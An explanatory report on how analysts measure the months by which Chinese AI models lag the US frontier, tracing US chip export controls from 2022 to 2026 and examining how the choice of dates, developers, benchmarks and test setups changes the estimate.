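# How many months a country's AI lags the frontier, and whether the lag shows that export controls work

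## What is compared, and what the export controls restrict

A country's lag in artificial intelligence (AI) is how long its models take to reach a given level of capability after the leading country's models have reached it. Nearly all published estimates compare China with the United States, and most are given in months. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted the sale to China of the chips used to train large AI models. Both supporters and critics of these export controls cite the lag.

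### Models, benchmarks and compute

The models compared are mostly large language models and the systems developed from them. Such a model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts while the model processes enormous amounts of text, code and images. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date, and a frontier model is at or near that level. Outsiders cannot test developers' unreleased models, so the comparison normally covers only models the public can use.

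A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks might be a few hundred graduate-level science questions, or faults in real software that the model must repair, where a repair counts as correct if the program then passes a set of tests. The result is usually the share of tasks that the model gets right. It shows which of two models did better, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret. If an American model scores 80% and a Chinese one 70%, the ten points may represent a few weeks of progress on one benchmark and a year on another. Analysts therefore convert the gap into time, for instance by finding when an American model first scored 70%. Months are a convenient unit because the large developers release new models several times a year, and they suit the policy debate, where the practical question is how long an advantage lasts.

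Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip like the H100, from the American designer Nvidia, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and a well-run training job might get 40% of that. Ten thousand such chips would finish the training in about 17 days, while one thousand would take nearly six months.

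AI developers need fast memory and fast links between chips as well as fast arithmetic. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so slow links leave processors idle. Memory speed matters most when the finished model is in use, because the chip must keep fetching the model's parameters to produce each new token. Developers also use compute for experiments that never become products and for serving customers. The US rules limit arithmetic speed, memory speed and, at times, the speed of the links.

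### The developers

Four Chinese developers appear repeatedly in the comparisons. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, began at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen. The usual American reference points are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini).

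The Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can download and run them. These are called open-weight models. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Comparing the best open-weight model with the best closed one is therefore often close to comparing China with the United States, but not identical, because American companies also publish weights and Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed.

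### The US controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. An exporter who wants to ship a listed item to a listed destination must apply for a license, and BIS publishes the policy officials use to judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial" the exporter can expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" the outcome is open. A change in this policy can therefore alter a control a good deal, even if the list of restricted chips stays the same.

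BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) was the first of the rules. According to the law firm notice *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (Thompson Hine, 2022), it took effect in stages: controls on chipmaking equipment on October 7, on Americans' support for advanced Chinese chip factories on October 12, and on advanced chips and supercomputers on October 21. Exporting high-performance chips, or computers containing them, to China now required a license, mostly under a presumption of denial. The rule also covered certain chips made in foreign factories that rely on American technology. Without that provision, it might not have applied to Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan. License applications for equipment going to factories in China were reviewed case by case if the factory's owner was headquartered in the United States or certain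 partner countries.

The 2022 limits left many sales legal. They covered a chip only if it had both high arithmetic speed and fast links to other chips, so Nvidia could sell China the A800 and H800, versions of its best products with slower links. The license requirement also depended on where the chip was shipped, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country could generally still buy restricted chips.

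BIS closed both openings a year later. On October 17, 2023, BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that a chip would need a license, regardless of its link speed, if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density, which is performance relative to chip area. BIS also required a license for sales anywhere in the world to any company that had its headquarters, or whose parent had its headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It added more types of chipmaking equipment to the controls as well. The release gave November 16 as the effective date of the chip rule, but the official text, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), has November 17.

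Chips for consumer products remained exempt. Exporters of some chips just below the limits had only to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a license. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, told reporters that the "vast majority of semiconductors will remain unrestricted", according to the journalist Josh Boak. Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, with modest arithmetic speed but fast memory. Chips could also still be rented through the cloud, since in the 2023 package BIS only asked the public for comments on the risks of cloud computing.

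The next large package of controls came on December 2, 2024, with some provisions binding only from December 31. It dealt mainly with China's ability to make its own chips. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tools, along with 140 additions to the Entity List, a register of organizations to which exports need special permission. The package also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, which BIS called "critical to both AI training and inference at scale" (inference is the running of a finished model). A Chinese factory that can produce a good processor still needs this memory to make a competitive AI chip. The rule (BIS, 2024) also extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made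 equipment. Some memory remained available under a license exception, and Nvidia could still sell the H20 with its memory.

That lasted until April 2025. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that the government had told it on April 9 that the H20 now needed a license for China, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two, which made link speed a criterion again. RTHK's *Nvidia set back by new US ban on H20 chip* (2025) described the H20 as the main chip that Nvidia could still legally sell in China, and reported that the company expected a charge of $5.5 billion. The requirement did not cover less powerful products.

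The government reversed course within months by agreeing to grant licenses, though it kept the license requirement. By late August, Fortune (2025) was quoting an Nvidia executive on the benefits of "every licensed sale". Because the government made this change through individual licenses rather than a published rule, the change has no effective date comparable to the others.

President Trump announced a larger relaxation on December 8, 2025. Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, and its American rival AMD could sell the MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, 2026. It moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if they have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes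 per second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles.

The conditions are strict on paper. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States, the exports must not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial, as do shipments to Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a license for an H200 in Shanghai than in Singapore.

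By then Chinese developers could also use chips abroad without owning them, by renting time in foreign data centers. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a plan for worldwide chip licensing, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Some exporters then wondered whether the 2023 license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still applied. BIS (2026) confirmed that it did in guidance of May 31, 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the requirement back to November 17, 2023. The guidance concerned the supply of chips to Chinese companies. Renting raised a separate problem, because the owner of the chips might be a Malaysian firm with no Chinese parent.

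BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has covered that case since November 19, 2026. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12 million, counted across linked data centers. That equals about 570 chips at the ceiling of the January rule, which is a small cluster for frontier training. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the seller meets reporting requirements.

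Rentals below the threshold stay legal, as does compute for commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users. Larger rentals may continue with permission, since officials will judge applications case by case. Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. It is disputed whether all such arrangements were lawful before November, and Morrison Foerster calls the government's assertions about past deployments "contestable".

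### Why the controls act at different speeds

Chip controls affect new purchases. Processors already in Chinese data centers keep running, and buyers who expect a restriction can stock up before it takes effect. When companies complained in 2023 that the first rule had come too abruptly, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The effect of a chip control therefore grows over time, as American developers move to newer hardware and the Chinese stock ages. It can also weaken quickly, as it may have done each time the government agreed to license the H20 or the H200.

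Equipment controls take longer to have an effect. Factories keep the machines they have already installed, so it takes some years for the controls to limit the number and quality of chips that China can make. The ban on support by Americans is an exception, because losing service engineers can disrupt a factory at once. Equipment controls affect an AI developer only if it depends on Chinese-made chips, and that dependence is partly a result of the chip controls.

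A developer that rents compute abroad keeps no hardware when the provider ends the contract and loses access the same day, so the November 2026 rule could affect training plans within months. Benchmark results would take longer to change, because a developer has to train, adjust and test a model before release. By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for little more than two weeks, and the Chinese models then available had been developed before it took effect.

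These delays make it risky to treat "the export controls" as one event that began in October 2022. A Chinese model from 2023 could have been trained on chips that were legal when its developer bought them. A model from 2026 might have been trained on older Nvidia chips, Chinese chips, rented foreign chips or some mixture.

### The official aim, and two questions

In 2022 BIS justified the controls mainly by citing military uses of computing, such as nuclear weapons design and battlefield decisions, and the surveillance of citizens of the People's Republic of China (PRC). BIS was most direct about AI in its December 2024 release, which gave two primary objectives. The first was "Slowing the PRC's development of advanced AI", with the future of warfare as the reason, and the second was "Impairing the PRC's development of an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". Official statements have since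 included commercial goals as well. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, said in a BIS release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Ten months later BIS (2026) presented the data center rule as a way to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements".

Neither of the 2024 objectives specifies a number of months. Slowing a country's development of AI means making it slower than it would otherwise have been, but the lag compares China with the United States. If China is eight months behind, it might have been eight months behind even if it could buy any chip it wanted. Estimating how much of the lag the controls caused therefore requires more evidence than measuring the lag itself.

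## Deciding which lag to measure

Before collecting scores to measure China's lag in months, an analyst has to choose which two events to time, which models represent each country, which capability to compare, and what period to cover. Each choice can change the answer by months.

### Looking back and looking ahead

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1-preview on several benchmarks, 130 days (4.3 months) later, on January 20, 2025.

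The 4.3 months were both China's backward-looking lag in January and its forward-looking lag in September. In January, DeepSeek had a capability that OpenAI had offered 4.3 months earlier. In September, DeepSeek still needed that long to reach the level OpenAI had then. Anyone could calculate the backward-looking lag from published scores as soon as R1 appeared, but any figure given in September for the forward-looking lag would have been a forecast about DeepSeek's chips, researchers and plans.

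The same problem affects any forward-looking series that runs up to the present. If China has not yet matched a US model, the length of that wait is unknown, so an analyst can average only the completed waits, and the recent ones are bound to be short. If China has already matched a US model released in the past six months, it took less than six months to do so. Around the end of 2025, the research group Epoch AI compared the two countries on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. No Chinese model had then passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so an average of completed waits would have left o3 out. On Epoch AI's later scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on January 27, 2026, is above o3, which makes that wait more than nine months long.

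Backward-looking lags avoid this bias, but they depend only on when the leader passed the follower's present level, so they miss any leap the leader has made since. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did not affect that figure, because Kimi K3 scored well below it. The same analyst projected that Chinese models would need 11 months from Mythos Preview's announcement to reach its level.

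Such projections depend heavily on the trend lines behind them. In scaling01's article, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on one index but never on the ECI. The forward-looking and backward-looking lags are equal only if both countries advance at the same steady pace. The difference matters because the policy debate is mostly about how long an American advantage will last, which is a forward-looking question, while most published figures are backward-looking.

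### Release dates and internal dates

The 4.3-month figure also depends on which DeepSeek release is used as the end date. On November 20, 2024, DeepSeek (2024) put a preview of R1 online and reported "o1-preview-level performance" on two mathematics benchmarks, AIME and MATH. Counting to that day gives 2.3 months. The American date is uncertain too, because OpenAI had demonstrated a more capable model than the one the public could use. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1-preview was an early version of o1, and the company published o1's scores the day it released o1-preview but did not yet release o1 itself.

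Mythos Preview shows how far apart the possible dates can be. Its system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, dates Anthropic's first internal use of an early version to February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 1.4 months later, and gave it only to a small number of partners for cyber defense. The public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, in June. Counting from the first internal use instead of Fable 5's release therefore adds about three and a half months to the lag of a Chinese developer that reaches this level. scaling01 used April 7, partly because the internal dates of most other models are unknown, and partly because the February version may not have been the one that Anthropic later tested.

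The delay was even longer for o3, which Epoch AI lists as published on December 20, 2024, and released on April 16, 2025. The lag from o3 to Kimi K2.5 is 13 months counted from publication and nine counted from release.

Chinese developers also hold models back, though sometimes only briefly. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights on July 27. The lag between internal models differs from the public lag only if the two countries' companies delay release by different amounts. If American companies use their models internally for four months before release and Chinese companies for one, the internal lag is three months longer than the public one.

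Outsiders do not know this difference. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that long delays are not new. GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, while Fable 5 came out about 114 days after Mythos finished, if Mythos finished in mid-February. So the delays may make the true lag longer than the public one without explaining why the public one has recently changed. The delays could still grow. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company whose AI speeds up its own research has a strong reason to keep that system to itself.

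Release dates are the right dates to use when asking what AI businesses or a foreign army can get. Testing whether export controls achieve the stated American aim of slowing China's development of AI would require internal dates, but nearly everyone uses release dates because they are public.

### Who stands for the country

Most estimates use a country's best model to represent the whole country. Epoch AI, for example, compares the highest-scoring Chinese model on each day with the record of the highest-scoring American ones. This method suits questions about a country's most advanced capability, but the result can depend on a single company. scaling01 found that by July 2026 Google had fallen behind the Chinese frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic held the American lead on that index, so comparing the third-best developer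 in each country might have given quite a different answer.

A lag based on a country's best model also doesn't reflect changes among the other companies behind it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and saw "growing depth" in China's AI sector, with more companies building models at the domestic frontier.

The best-model lag also doesn't reflect how much AI a country can run. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, the lag is zero, yet the country with more chips can serve about ten times as many users or put ten times as many AI agents to work on research. The real situation is not far from this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.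 Anthropic, which supports the export controls, says in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in compute but that Chinese labs are "not far behind" on model intelligence. Chip controls could in principle greatly reduce the amount of AI work done in China while hardly changing the best-model lag.

A lag in use is different from a lag in performance. In 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, but noted that they were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, expects open-weight models to have most of their influence through research and global adoption, which move more slowly than the frontier.

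Many of the published figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Epoch AI finds the two gaps very similar, but the overlap is fairly recent. Lambert recalls that the leading open models used to be almost always Meta's Llama models, so the open-closed lag was then mostly a lag between American companies. Epoch AI put the average open-closed lag from January 2023 to October 2025 at three months, but its average for China since 2023 was seven. Part of that difference may come from the two analyses using different rules for what counts as catching up.

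The overlap could also end. If Moonshot and DeepSeek kept their next models closed, the open-closed lag would grow even though China had lost no ground. The export controls apply to Chinese companies whether or not they publish weights, so the country comparison is the relevant one for judging the controls. The open-closed comparison is better for estimating when attackers will be able to run a capability without the developer's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is concerned with that question and measures the gap in hacking ability.

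### Which capability

Kimi K3's lag in its first week depended on the test. Axios reported that it beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website, so China had no lag there. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scaling01 noted that it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list, 24 covered vision and agent tasks and none covered cyber. The list included very little mathematics, so it could not have revealed the weakness in that subject.

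The comparison with o1-preview varies in the same way. According to the newsletter issue *DeepSeek Takes On OpenAI, Robots Fold Laundry*, the November preview of R1 scored 52.5% on AIME, against 44.6% for o1-preview, and 91.6% on MATH, against 85.5%. It scored lower than o1-preview on graduate-level science questions, a coding benchmark and logic puzzles. The 2.3-month lag therefore applies to competition mathematics, since R1 had not yet caught up in science.

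Even the full R1 had not clearly caught up with o1-preview. On Epoch AI's ECI, it scored 139, comfortably above o1-preview's 134, which would make the lag on that scale shorter than 4.3 months. But on the reasoning benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 fell 12.1 points short. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out. Depending on the tests and which release counts, DeepSeek's lag behind o1-preview was 2.3, 4.3 or 8.5 months.

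The measured lag can vary even within a single field, such as hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot keep a long task going. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities.

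Cyber ability is more relevant than a general score to the military concerns behind the controls, and coding ability is more relevant to the commercial ones. But fewer tests measure a specific capability. CAISI's preliminary cyber estimate for Kimi K3 came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models. General indexes use more data, but Lambert cautions that an average can hide a dramatic difference on one test.

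### One reading or an average

A backward-looking lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, and then drops suddenly. If no stronger Chinese model had followed R1, the lag would have grown from 4.3 months on January 20, 2025, to 5.3 months by February 20. New models prompt people to measure the lag, so many people measure it just after a release, when it is close to a low point. For example, scaling01 began writing about Kimi K3 a day after its announcement.

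An average smooths out these jumps. According to Epoch AI, China's lag has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, with a mean of seven. It was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. But the mean spans several versions of the chip controls, so it cannot show whether the lag responded to any of the changes.

Claims about the trend also depend on which lag is measured. In February 2026 Lambert described the open-closed gap as holding steady at about six months. In August Cloutier and colleagues concluded that open models were catching up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. This took 8.5 months for reasoning models and roughly five to six for the agents that followed. That time could shrink even if open models took longer to match the later closed models of each era, so the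 two findings do not necessarily conflict.

### A checklist for published lags

The answers below are for one official estimate. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

| Question | CAISI's eight months |
|---|---|
| Does the figure look back, or is it a forecast? | It looks back, comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier US models. |
| Do the dates refer to internal use, announcement or public release, and is the choice the same for both sides? | Public release for both. |
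| Who represents each side, and is the comparison between countries or between open and closed models? | The most capable public models of each country. The Chinese one is open-weight. |
| Which capability does it cover? | An aggregate of several fields. |
| Is it a reading at one date or an average? | One reading, from April 2026, soon after the model's release. |

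## Choosing the tests and running them fairly

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags the frontier by eight months depends on which tests CAISI chose. CAISI wrote that, by DeepSeek's own published scores, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both figures describe the same model at the same time, so the fourfold difference comes from which tests each side chose and how it ran them.

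### One model on two sets of tests

CAISI ran nine benchmarks from five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held-out, meaning that the questions are not public and developers cannot train on them. CAISI built one of these, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. A limited number of third parties may have seen the semi-private puzzles. The table gives CAISI's scores in percent.

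| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and PhD-level science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
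| PortBench (held-out) | Rewriting programs | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |

On the three mathematics tests, V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 and ahead of Opus 4.6. An analyst who had run only those tests would have found hardly any lag. V4 Pro was more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The widest gap, 39 points, was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, though CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks, so it is less certain than the others. CAISI later described CTF-Archive-Diamond as public, so secrecy alone cannot explain why V4 Pro did worse on CAISI's suite.

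DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares the model with its rivals on 22 benchmarks. Only two of these, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, are also in CAISI's suite. The results are mixed. V4 Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 in competitive programming (a rating of 3206 against 3168) but well behind it on Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks (67.9% against 75.1%).

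DeepSeek estimated from reasoning tests that V4 Pro was "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the leading models, not just two. Chris McGuire, who supports the export controls, quoted that estimate in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) as if it covered the model as a whole. DeepSeek also tested the model on 30 coding tasks from its own engineers' work. V4 Pro solved 67%, and Claude Opus 4.5, then five months old, solved 70%. On these internal tasks, DeepSeek therefore found a longer lag than CAISI had inferred from DeepSeek's benchmark table.

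Developers have many tests to choose from. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counted 231 benchmarks that companies highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than the four-month-old Opus 4.6.

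Kimi K3 had a similar spread a month later. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. scaling01 put Kimi K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Neither index belongs to a developer, so the choice of tests matters even when nobody is promoting a product. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was strong in both.

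### Objections to CAISI's evaluation

Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, so they must trust CAISI's scores. CAISI has advised evaluators with non-public tests to share a representative sample of tasks, the settings they used, and how they check transcripts for cheating. For V4 Pro, it published the main settings and promised a fuller description of PortBench. That lets other researchers criticize the method but not reproduce the scores. The problem is smaller for ARC-AGI-2, since CAISI doesn't own it and the ARC Prize Foundation could repeat the test.

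Critics can also object that the U.S. government is evaluating a rival country's models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, the release included a pledge that the department "will ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". This is a conflict of interest, but it isn't obvious which result would suit the department. Officials could cite a long lag as proof that the controls work, or a short one as a reason to tighten them.

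CAISI's main reply is that it committed to its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. If so, it did not drop the tests on which V4 Pro did well, and the table above supports this because it includes the three mathematics tests. One of CAISI's charts shows only the tests on which V4 Pro trailed, but the eight-month estimate comes from the whole suite. A suite fixed in advance could still favor American models, for instance by giving a lot of weight to the kinds of task that American companies train for.

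The suite also changes between evaluations. Five of the nine benchmarks were not in the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation that CAISI published in December 2025. By July 2026 CAISI had added an exploit-writing test and dropped ARC-AGI-2, its only benchmark for abstract reasoning, which had a fifth of the weight in the eight-month estimate. On the July suite, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was about six months old. Removing ARC-AGI-2 may therefore account for some of the apparent fall in the lag from eight months to six.

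CAISI's second reply is that it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to rule out errors in how it ran the model. The scores agree, at 90.1% and 90%, so CAISI's copy of V4 Pro was not badly broken. But this check is easy to pass, because GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions that a model can answer without tools. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested.

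SWE-bench Verified is a harder check, and the scores there disagree. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74% and 79%. Opus 4.6 therefore leads by 0.2 points in DeepSeek's table and by five in CAISI's. CAISI says that its scores on this benchmark tend to be low, probably because of its instructions, agent software and token limits, but V4 Pro's score dropped more than Opus 4.6's. Chance may account for some of that difference, but CAISI's setup may also have suited V4 Pro less well. If so, it may help explain the wide gaps on PortBench and the hacking challenges, where CAISI used the same setup. It is less likely to explain the gap on ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI does not list among its agent tests.

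The last objection is to the price comparison, for which CAISI excluded US models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more. A different filter would have left a different model to compare it with, possibly a much more expensive one, so the filter matters a good deal to any claim about value for money, but it doesn't affect the eight-month lag.

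Only the objection about agent software could shorten CAISI's estimate of the lag, though nobody has shown by how much. It does not make a two-month lag plausible, since DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months.

### Private tests against public ones

An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks from 2026 compared eight private tests with nine public ones. For each test, it recorded when a closed model first reached a series of scores and how many months later an open-weight model did the same, which gave about 110 measurements of the lag. Open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on the private tests and four to six on the public ones. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

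The analysis compares open models with closed ones. Repeating it with only Chinese open models gave almost the same result from July 2024 onward. Before then, the Chinese lag was notably longer than the lag for open models overall, because Meta's models were the best open ones. The private-test figure also agrees with CAISI's eight months without using CAISI's data, which is some evidence against the suspicion that CAISI, a government agency, designed its evaluation to show a long lag.

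The authors list several weaknesses. Developers reported some of the 2023 and 2024 scores themselves. Few benchmarks have tested every important model, so someone had to judge whether a missing model would have changed a wait. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgments, and the authors overruled some of them. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed side more chances of a lucky early score. Several "private" tests are not completely private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and the ARC puzzles pass through the servers of the companies whose models take the test. Both kinds of exposure would help closed models and make the lag measured on private tests too long.

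The private and public benchmarks are also different tests, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of subject or difficulty. For example, all three benchmarks in the reasoning category, where open models lagged most, were private.

Two other benchmarks get around this by splitting one set of tasks into a public and a private part. *GIM* (2026), whose tasks combine several cognitive skills, estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately on each part. The two estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no model did notably better on the public questions. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests how well models use real software tools, with 500 tasks in each half. On average, OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on the public half, Anthropic's 4.8 and open models 3.8, while Kimi K2.5 did slightly better on the private half. If Chinese developers had trained on the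 public tasks more than American ones had, their models should have shown the larger gaps. *MCP-Atlas* treats these gaps as worth monitoring, not as evidence of memorization.

Both benchmarks are recent, so most of the models probably had little chance to train on the public questions. The benchmarks therefore cannot show what happens after a test has been online for years. But they suggest that the longer lag on private tests is partly due to something other than secrecy, and difficulty is an obvious candidate.

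### Tests that have become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Saturation shortens the measured lag, because the leading model has little room to score higher than the others. The three mathematics tests in CAISI's suite are clearly saturated. In July, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on SMT 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, although Mythos Preview led GLM-5.2 by almost 40 points on PortBench.

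The same thing had happened with older tests. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Averaging the two tests with equal weight gives a gap of 17 points, about half the gap on Cybench.

When a test is saturated, several models bunch together near the top, and their order changes from one run to the next. An analyst can drop any test on which the leading models are within the margin of error of each other and recalculate the lag. Cloutier and colleagues went further and chose a new set of benchmarks for each era of AI, since developers keep improving on a popular test until it is saturated. Tests can also be too hard. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by two government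 institutes, Kimi K3 achieved the most severe kind of exploit on none of 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models achieved it on an average of 20. The zero shows that Kimi K3 was behind on that measure, but not how close it was to its first success.

### Training on the test

If a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions, the model's score partly reflects memory, a problem called contamination. Contamination shortens China's measured lag if it affects Chinese models more than American ones, and lengthens it if American models are more affected.

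One sign is a large drop in score between an old test and a new one of the same kind. The blogger gleech looked for this by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In the first of three data sets, from Artificial Analysis, Chinese models seemed clearly to drop more than Western ones. In the second, Chinese models fell by 19.4% and Western ones by 15.6%. In the third, the figures were 11.2% and 10.8%. gleech attributed the weak replications to the poor models in those data sets. That may be right, but three comparisons, one of which found almost no gap, are thin evidence for a national difference.

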